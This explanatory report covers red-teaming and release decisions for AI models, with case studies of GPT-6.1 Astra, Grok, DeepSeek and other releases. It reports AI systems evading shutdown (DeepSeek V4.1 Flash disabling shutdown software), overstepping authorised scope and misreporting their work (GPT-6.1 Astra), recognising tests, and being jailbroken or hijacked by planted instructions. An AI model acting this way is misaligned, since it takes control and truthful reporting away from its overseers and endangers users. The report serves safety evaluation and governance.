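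Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. This was more useful than a rushed test that found no problems, which readers could have mistaken for evidence of safety.

### Why a short test can look clean

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. In each case, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the system answer requests related to biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the first system, because an attack that was already public worked. It took over seven hours on the second, because the expert had to develop a new attack. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

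Testers given one hour would have broken the first system but probably found nothing in the second. A developer could then have concluded that the second system was secure, even though the testers needed only about six more hours to break it.

The 40-fold increase is real progress, which the institute credits to better safety training, extra monitoring and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks. General capability seems to have contributed little. In a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in the models' capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

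The figure does not apply to all systems or harms, though. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It also depends heavily on who is attacking, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

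Skilled testers could still break newer models within hours. The institute took six hours to develop the jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

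### A budget in expert days

Suppose a flaw takes an expert 40 hours to find on average. Assume also that the expert works eight hours a day and has the same chance of finding it in every hour, no matter how long the search has already lasted. The probability of finding it within t hours is then

1 − e^(−t/40).

The last column of the table shows the probability that the model has the flaw despite a clean result, assuming a 50% chance before testing.

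| Expert days | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance that the flaw is there after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 45% |
| 5 | 63% | 27% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

The expert takes five days on average to find the flaw, but would still miss it 37% of the time in a five-day test, because some searches take much longer than average. A 95% chance of finding it requires 15 days.

Assuming a constant hourly chance of success probably overstates how often short tests succeed. If the expert first has to get past a filter and then the model's refusals, and each step takes 20 hours on average, the chance of success in one day drops from 18% to 6%. The chance in five days hardly changes, at 59%.

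Nobody knows the average search time before testing begins, so the developer should try several values. If the flaw took seven hours to find on average, like the one in the UK institute's second system, testers would find it within one day 68% of the time. If it took 400 hours, they would find it within 20 days only 33% of the time.

The number of experts matters as much as the number of days. In three working days, one expert would have a 45% chance of finding the 40-hour flaw, while five experts searching independently would have a 95% chance. Their chance would be lower if all five began with the same well-known jailbreaks. Readers can therefore learn little from the disclosed testing periods for Claude Opus 4.6 and other models unless the developers also state how many people did the testing.

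Testing for several harms also leaves less time for each. Suppose the company behind the homework chatbot can afford 20 expert days and divides them equally among four harms, each with one 40-hour flaw. It has a 63% chance of finding any one flaw but only a 16% chance of finding all four. Raising the chance of finding all four to 95% would take about 87 expert days. If the company can't afford that, it should spend most of its days on the harm that would be worst to miss, such as encouragement of self-harm, and record how little time the others received.

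## Deciding whether to release, delay or stop

After its 20 expert days, the company behind the homework chatbot will have to weigh a list of failures against a launch date. It will decide better if it has agreed beforehand which results would stop the release and who has the power to stop it.

### Thresholds agreed before testing

A release threshold is a test result that the developer has agreed in advance will delay or stop a release. Developers need to set the threshold early because people with a launch date to meet can persuade themselves to accept almost any finding. OpenAI had no such threshold for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

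Large developers also set thresholds for what a model can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level. The rating meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards before it could release the model.

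Thresholds can go out of date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold as evidence of growing risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and began rewriting its safety rules.

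Thresholds for catastrophes are of little use to a small company. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a second OpenAI policy defines a systemic risk as an event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A homework chatbot could do serious harm and still fall far below both thresholds.

The homework company could instead multiply how bad each failure is by how often it will happen. That works for comparing similar harms, but across very different ones it means that enough trivial failures outweigh a death. It is safer to set a separate limit for each harm. If pupils send 20,000 requests a day, the company's rules might look like this:

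| What the testers find | Expected frequency in use | Decision agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot encourages self-harm in a long conversation | Once a month | Stop the release until a repair passes retesting |
| It gives dangerous instructions when a pupil photographs the request | Once a week | Release without photo uploads |
| It leaves a pupil's mistake uncorrected | 200 times a day (1% of requests) | Release at this rate, delay at a higher one |
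| It returns an insult after 20 hostile messages | A few times a day | Release and monitor |

The company stops the release because of the rarest failure, not the most common one. It can only estimate how often each failure happens, so it should be most cautious about the failures where an underestimate would do the most damage.

### Who can stop a release

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on red-teaming or closely related tasks. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before release. The researchers call this treating red-teaming as "the last pass". By then, fixing a basic flaw can mean rebuilding much of the product and missing the launch date.

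Several participants had felt pressure to find fewer problems. One recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the "blue team", the defenders, win. Another had tested an AI weather service. At first, the fake disasters his team got it to produce amused managers, who thought they might work as advertising. Then the testers paused the service's weather sensors through a flaw in its basic design that the defenders could not fix. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

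Testers often had too little standing to resist. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. An engineer at an online retailer said her company didn't want to be the least compliant in its industry on AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least", which was enough to avoid regulators' attention.

The participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming. The researchers also interviewed mostly testers, not the managers they complained about, so the interviews can't show how common such pressure is, in China or elsewhere. But in any country, problems get harder to fix as a launch approaches. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, while the design is still easy to change.

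A veto should therefore belong to someone whose job doesn't depend on the launch date and who hears the results directly from the testers. At the homework company, this could be a director with no responsibility for sales, advised by a school counsellor on anything involving self-harm. If the chief executive can overrule the veto, the company should require written reasons, which would at least make it harder to ignore a finding quietly.

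### Retesting after a repair

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a problem that OpenAI fixed before release. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether an AI agent will help someone evade this screening. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, including one with the biology filters switched off.

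Without the filters, earlier OpenAI models refused every request on this benchmark, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, but a user could have applied the same help to the dangerous sequence. The versions with full safeguards blocked every request, so an ordinary customer would not have received this help. The weakness still mattered because an attacker might bypass the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

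SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without filters now refused 100% of the requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The repair was quick and useful, but the retest used the benchmark that had exposed the problem, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model would refuse similar requests on other tasks.

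What a developer must retest depends on what it changed. Adding a filter doesn't change the model, so earlier results for the model alone still hold, and testers need to attack only the finished product again. Retraining can change any of the model's answers, so the developer should repeat the whole test plan. If it can't finish before the launch date, it should delay the launch.

### Turning red-team hours into an estimate of risk

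Limits like the homework company's work for harms that testers can count, but not for a disaster that may never happen, such as an attack planned with a model's help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might estimate that kind of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices, meaning people with little expertise and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

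The developer works through six steps:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-team members try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards), and plots the requests each tester has fulfilled against the hours spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the testers, which would interrupt their work. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time whenever a tester would have lost one.
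4. The developer combines the testers' curves and extends them, to estimate how long a novice would spend evading the safeguards for any number of requests.
5. Specialists estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is with and without an unprotected assistant.
6. The developer calculates the expected damage with the protected assistant and subtracts the damage expected if the assistant didn't exist.

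The expected damage per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The red team's results enter through p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day with an unprotected assistant, r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days of evasion, so

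p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

In other words, the novice gets the same help but needs longer to get it, and some will give up first.

In this hypothetical example, ten novices a year each try for 100 days, and each success causes $100 million of damage. With an unprotected assistant, a novice makes two requests a day. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per request, a novice makes 100 requests instead of 200, as many as in 50 days with an unprotected assistant. The chances of success below are invented.

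| | Unprotected help obtained in 100 days | Chance of success | Expected damage per year | Increase caused by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | None | 1% | $10 million | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 days' worth | 5% | $50 million | $40 million |
| Half a day of evasion per request | 50 days' worth | 2% | $20 million | $10 million |
| A day and a half of evasion per request | 25 days' worth | 1.2% | $12 million | $2 million |

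If the developer had set its threshold at an increase of $5 million a year, it could release the assistant only with the stronger safeguards.

The red team keeps searching after release, because far more people can then look for and share jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that the developer couldn't block. With their example values, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices needed time to use what they had learned, so a response within one month was fast enough.

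### The assumptions that carry the result

The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices and repairs a new jailbreak. If somebody posts one online and nobody blocks it, every novice can use it instead of searching for their own, and the increase in the last row of the table eventually grows from $2 million to $40 million. The imaginary developer therefore updates its safeguards every 24 hours, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market.

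The red team also has to be better at evading safeguards than the novices it stands in for, or the developer will overestimate how long novices need. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them large sums for success and make sure they own no shares in the company. Apart from routine patching, the developer also wouldn't train the model on the testers' prompts, since that could make the safeguards good at stopping only those testers.

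The calculation makes some doubtful simplifications. It treats the number of attempts per year as fixed and assumes that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, but a capable assistant might also lead more people to try, or help them do more damage. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false and suggest choosing cautious values to compensate. But they warn that too much caution would cause false alarms, and they call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

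The case also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues defended that assumption in 2025, partly by arguing that models seemed unable to fake good behaviour reliably. Models now recognise tests so often that a developer would need new evidence for that assumption.

This approach suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests, but not those that someone could cause in a day with a few answers, because the damage would come before any repair. Writing the argument down is still useful whatever the final number is, because anyone who disagrees can point to the estimate they would change.

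Developers haven't yet reached this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks without human help. OpenAI had intended to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. According to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it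 reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

The previous version had scored perfectly on a test for a similar problem, so a perfect score evidently doesn't guarantee that the next version will behave well. OpenAI built the test after the attack on Hugging Face to measure whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

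These were alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. They cover more than red-teaming does, and often involve no attack on the model. For example, the alignment tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra check whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that testing can stop a release, but little evidence of how much red-teaming contributed.

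Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but disliked that OpenAI had made it alone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix its cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

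Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate withholding it. But Baronchelli pointed out that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without the scores or the threshold, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the threshold in advance.

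OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on deception, one of the problems reported in GPT-6.1. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's precautions at each stage and how it responds to incidents and discloses them. During research, OpenAI isolates models from other systems. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After public release, it guards against misuse and against misbehaviour by the model itself.

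### Learning from release

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned and published an essay about it in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), his main complaint was about "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson wants precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as it had just done with GPT-6.1 Astra.

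OpenAI has long argued that real use reveals problems no laboratory would find, and good evidence supports this. Microsoft learned only after release that people would chat with Bing for two hours. No company can hire enough testers to imitate millions of users, and attackers will invent jailbreaks that a red team didn't think of.

But users receive harmful outputs while the developer learns from the release. The total is roughly the number of harmful outputs per day multiplied by the days it takes to notice and fix the problem. If a fault affects 0.01% of the homework chatbot's 20,000 daily requests, and noticing and fixing it takes 30 days, pupils will receive 60 harmful answers. That is acceptable if the answers explain fractions confusingly, but not if they encourage self-harm.

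OpenAI's argument therefore holds for harms that are mild, easy to notice and quick to reverse, such as an irritating tone. Robinson's argument holds when a single failure could kill people or do irreversible damage, such as when a model helps someone make a weapon or an agent breaks into a hospital's computers. People in aviation also learn from accidents, but only after manufacturers have tested the aircraft and regulators have approved it.

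Some harms fit neither argument neatly. A pupil who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot may never complain, so the developer may not learn of the harm even after release. The developer would have to look for such harms deliberately, for example by following a group of users over several months.

Developers can reduce their losses by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, then to its paying customers over the following days. A short first stage will reveal common faults but probably not rare ones. If the homework company let in 1% of its pupils for a week, they would send about 1,400 requests, and a fault that affects 0.01% of requests would have a 13% chance of appearing.

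### Why open-weight models need more testing first

Iterative deployment also depends on the developer being able to change the model after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retrain it, add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and none of those measures affects copies already downloaded. The developer can publish a repaired version, but users have to choose to install it, and an attacker will keep the old one.

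If the homework company released an open-weight model with the same fault and the same amount of use, and users kept their original copies for three years, they would receive about 2,190 harmful answers instead of 60. To keep the total at 60, the harm rate would have to be about 36 times lower. The company would then need about 1.1 million clean trials before release, compared with about 30,000 for the model it runs itself. The difference would be smaller if many users installed the repair, and larger if the company was slow to notice faults in copies it can't monitor.

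For deliberate misuse, more trials are not enough. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that someone who has the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without any filter. Once somebody shares a retrained copy, misusers need to spend almost no time on evasion, so the developer should use the row for an assistant without safeguards in the misuse calculation. Clymer and colleagues' case would then fail, because it relies on restricting access within a month.

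A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters should first retrain the model as an attacker would and test what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the retrained version is too dangerous, better refusals won't make the model safe to publish, and the developer should keep the parameters private or remove the dangerous ability before release. Clymer and colleagues mention another possible argument for release, that open-weight models may offset their danger by making society more resilient, for example by helping people find and fix security flaws. A developer that relies on this argument needs evidence that the benefit will arrive before the harm, since it can't take the model back if it's wrong.

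## What happened when models were released with little or no known red-teaming

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. Other developers have released models with little published evidence that anyone had red-teamed them first, and outsiders then found their weaknesses. We can compare these releases by what testing is on record, what the model did in use, how soon and easily outsiders discovered it, and what the developer then changed.

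### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had promised to be open about its models' abilities and risks, as Nolan noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results.

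Even if Hendrycks was right, such tests measure only a model's abilities. A red team would have checked whether Grok 4 would help people who intended harm.

On 10 and 11 July an anonymous researcher sent Grok 4 a series of harmful requests, mostly in plain words and sometimes with a remark that they were for educational purposes. Grok 4 gave instructions for making nerve agents and drugs, and a method of suicide. Its visible reasoning sometimes included a statement that a request was dangerous and illegal, just before it complied. The researcher concluded that the model had "no meaningful safety guardrails", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. These were examples rather than a count, so they can't be used to calculate an attack success rate.

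Other testers jailbroke Grok 4 within 48 hours by combining several attack methods, according to the OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025). This is weaker evidence about xAI, because skilled attackers get past most new models within hours or days. Leading models much more rarely answer such requests when nobody has tried to trick them.

Researchers at rival companies criticised the release. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI thought it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Microsoft reached a similar view even though it sells access to Grok 4. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), a page for its cloud customers, warns that the model did worse in the company's safety and jailbreak tests than other models it offers. Microsoft advised customers to add safety instructions and a content filter, and to run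 their own tests before using the model in a product.

xAI's first repairs came within a week. It apparently added filters that looked for certain words, but the researcher's original methods still worked. On 20 August, six weeks after the release, came xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The company had sent the model thousands of harmful requests in six languages, and reported that it answered no more than 1% of them, even with jailbreaks added. It did worse on a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, where it complied 14% of the time.

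xAI credited much of the improvement to a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt. The figures describe the model with these additions, so they can't show how the July version would have scored. The card also makes clear how much depended on the safeguards. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored at least 60%, compared with 22% for human experts.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that about a week after the card appeared, Grok 4 still answered a plain request for instructions on making sarin, a nerve agent. Soon afterwards, the model refused. One possible explanation is that xAI had tested mainly requests that stated a harmful purpose. The card describes the test requests as "demonstrating clear intent", and a model trained to look for intent may well answer a request that mentions none.

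The same critique faults xAI for relying on its safeguards without reporting any red-teaming of them, and for quietly deleting a paragraph about tests by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the deleted paragraph, a version of Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as could other leading models. So at least one outside body had tested the model by August, though the deleted paragraph doesn't show whether it did so before the release.

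xAI also published a set of rules for managing risk that August. They allowed the company to release a model only if it lied less than half the time on a benchmark of honesty under pressure. A week later xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports had lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that this was not a serious concern in a model meant for coding. That may be true, but xAI made the exception after setting the limit, which is what a limit agreed in advance should prevent. It had involved outsiders more by 2026, when it gave them an early version of Grok 4.20 to red-team, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

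### The earlier Grok's antisemitic posts

In the week Grok 4 was released, shortly before the launch, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". People often confuse this scandal with the release of Grok 4. xAI apologised and blamed the instructions it had given the chatbot, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, notes that this line was missing from the instructions xAI had published.

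If xAI's account is right, the fault arose in the finished product, and tests of the model alone could have missed it. But Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a change of instructions doesn't push other companies' models into racism. On this view, the instructions only exposed a weakness already in the model. Both explanations could be partly true. Either way, a red team that attacked the chatbot after each change of instructions might have found the problem.

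Grok 4 then had a milder form of the same fault. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about its predecessor and sometimes repeated the name used in them. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. The questions were so ordinary that users noticed within days, and xAI changed the instructions again.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, X, which xAI owned, made it easy for users to have Grok edit photos that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

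xAI's published tests from just before this concern a different kind of use. For xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, the company sent the chat model single requests that broke its safety policy, and the model answered 5–7% of them. xAI also described filters against several kinds of harmful request, including requests for child sexual abuse material. A low rate in such a test is little guide to how an image editor will treat a stranger's photograph, because the request may be only a few harmless-looking words about clothes. The company had also had a warning. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that its video generator made topless clips of a famous singer without being asked for nudity.

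Users could get Grok to make sexualised images without a jailbreak, and within days the problem was obvious to anyone reading X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the largest estimate, using a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies some three million sexualised images in all. The group estimated that 23,000 of these appeared to show children. That figure rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

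The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two estimates cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together. Neither is a count of real victims. The campaign group did not look at the users' requests, so its total includes images of invented people and perhaps of some users who had asked Grok to edit their own pictures. Even if only one in ten of the images in that total showed a real person who hadn't agreed to it, that would be about 300,000 images in less than two weeks.

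On 9 January X began letting only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's replies. Several days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. These changes did not fully fix the problem. In tests that Reuters published in early February, reporters asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round. It did so even when they told it the person had not consented.

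Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before adding them, as European law requires of the largest platforms. Opening an investigation does not mean that a regulator has found that the company broke the law.

### DeepSeek's models

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download, with a paper that dealt mainly with the model's abilities. Safety test results followed in September, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of GPT-4o, and said the filters on its own service made the model safer. By then, R1 had been available to download for eight months without those results, and the download did not include the filters.

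Less than two weeks after R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 prompts from HarmBench on the model with an automated attack, and all 50 succeeded.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a broader comparison, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (30 September 2025). CAISI tested R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks covered abilities as well as security.

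| | DeepSeek's most secure model (R1-0528) | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered, with a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Likelihood that an agent follows an attacker's instructions | 12 times as high | Baseline |

The second row covers "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads while working for someone else. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords.

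One reason for caution about the comparison is that CAISI was carrying out a White House plan to assess Chinese AI, and the announcement quotes the US commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates". The test conditions may also have favoured the American models. CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the filters on DeepSeek's own service did not apply. Outsiders can't run GPT-5 or Claude that way, so their developers' filters may have helped them. Still, many of DeepSeek's users run a downloaded model without filters, and the set-up alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

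Later tests by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, largely resolve the objection about filters because they used DeepSeek's own service. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, so it had clearly had some safety training and was better protected in that respect than the first version of Grok 4. But three simple attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every field, and the model's answers remained almost as capable as usual.

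The quickest of these attacks took about 15 minutes because someone had already published it on social media for use against the previous model, V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4 Pro. DeepSeek could have found this weakness before release by running a regression test on public jailbreaks, which takes little effort.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 tests that Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran on DeepSeek's next model, V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. The tests mainly measured how the model behaves as an agent, not whether it refuses harmful requests. It was safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including blackmail scenarios. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2%. Fangcun cautioned that the model often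 seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published its first policy on severe risks. Before it releases any model's parameters, it will now test the model without the filters on its service, for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of human control. Requirements depend on how the model compares with its rivals, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains:

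- **L1.** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can release it under its standard procedure.
- **L2.** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must reduce the risks and get approval from an ethics committee.
- **L3.** The model reaches the level of the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release the parameters only if its analysis shows a margin of safety.

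Comparing a model with its rivals makes some sense, because withholding a model achieves little if a more dangerous one is already free to download. But it means that if another company publishes a riskier model, DeepSeek's next one could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. The policy sets no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analyses for the top level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the committee's members come from inside the company, including its product and operations teams, and that it invites outside experts when needed. DeepSeek does promise to keep the teams that test a model separate from those that release it, and to explain in each model card which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish.

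### Newer Chinese open-weight models

DeepSeek's results don't hold for every Chinese developer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI's tests, dated three weeks after the release, had mixed results.

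To test how easily GLM-5.2 could be hijacked, CAISI had it work as an agent with simulated emails, calendars and documents. CAISI planted 31 publicly known attacks in this material and used whichever worked best in trial runs for the real test. None hijacked the model. CAISI also used a program that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones.

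CAISI then sent the model 30 requests about cyberattacks that were openly malicious, like those in xAI's tests of Grok 4. The model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved writing code to exploit a security flaw and didn't mention a malicious purpose. Anyone who looked only at the results from the 30 requests would have thought the model much better protected than it was. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

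As with DeepSeek, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters and the American models with the safeguards their customers get. Its results cover only misuse through prompting, not the removal of the model's refusals.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 received an even quicker check. The company began offering the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the parameters by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, came out on 23 July. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated company-network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders.

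The results appeared before Moonshot was due to release the parameters, while it could still change its mind. The evaluators looked only at cyberattacks, though, and tested what the model could do more thoroughly than how well it would resist misuse.

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026, it said it had added safeguards against malicious requests and would limit the most sensitive hacking features to approved security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But Z.ai also released the model's parameters, as NIST notes, so the access limits applied only to its own service.

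### GPT-4o's hurried tests and the lawsuits

OpenAI did have GPT-4o red-teamed before releasing it on 13 May 2024. According to the system card OpenAI published that August, more than 100 outside testers attacked successive versions of the model from early March to late June. They had been testing for about two months when the text version came out, and they continued while OpenAI prepared the voice features.

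The rush affected a separate set of tests, for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed these tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests, and Windows Central quotes a source who said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI told the Post it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

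Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot, which was using GPT-4o, gave their son information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

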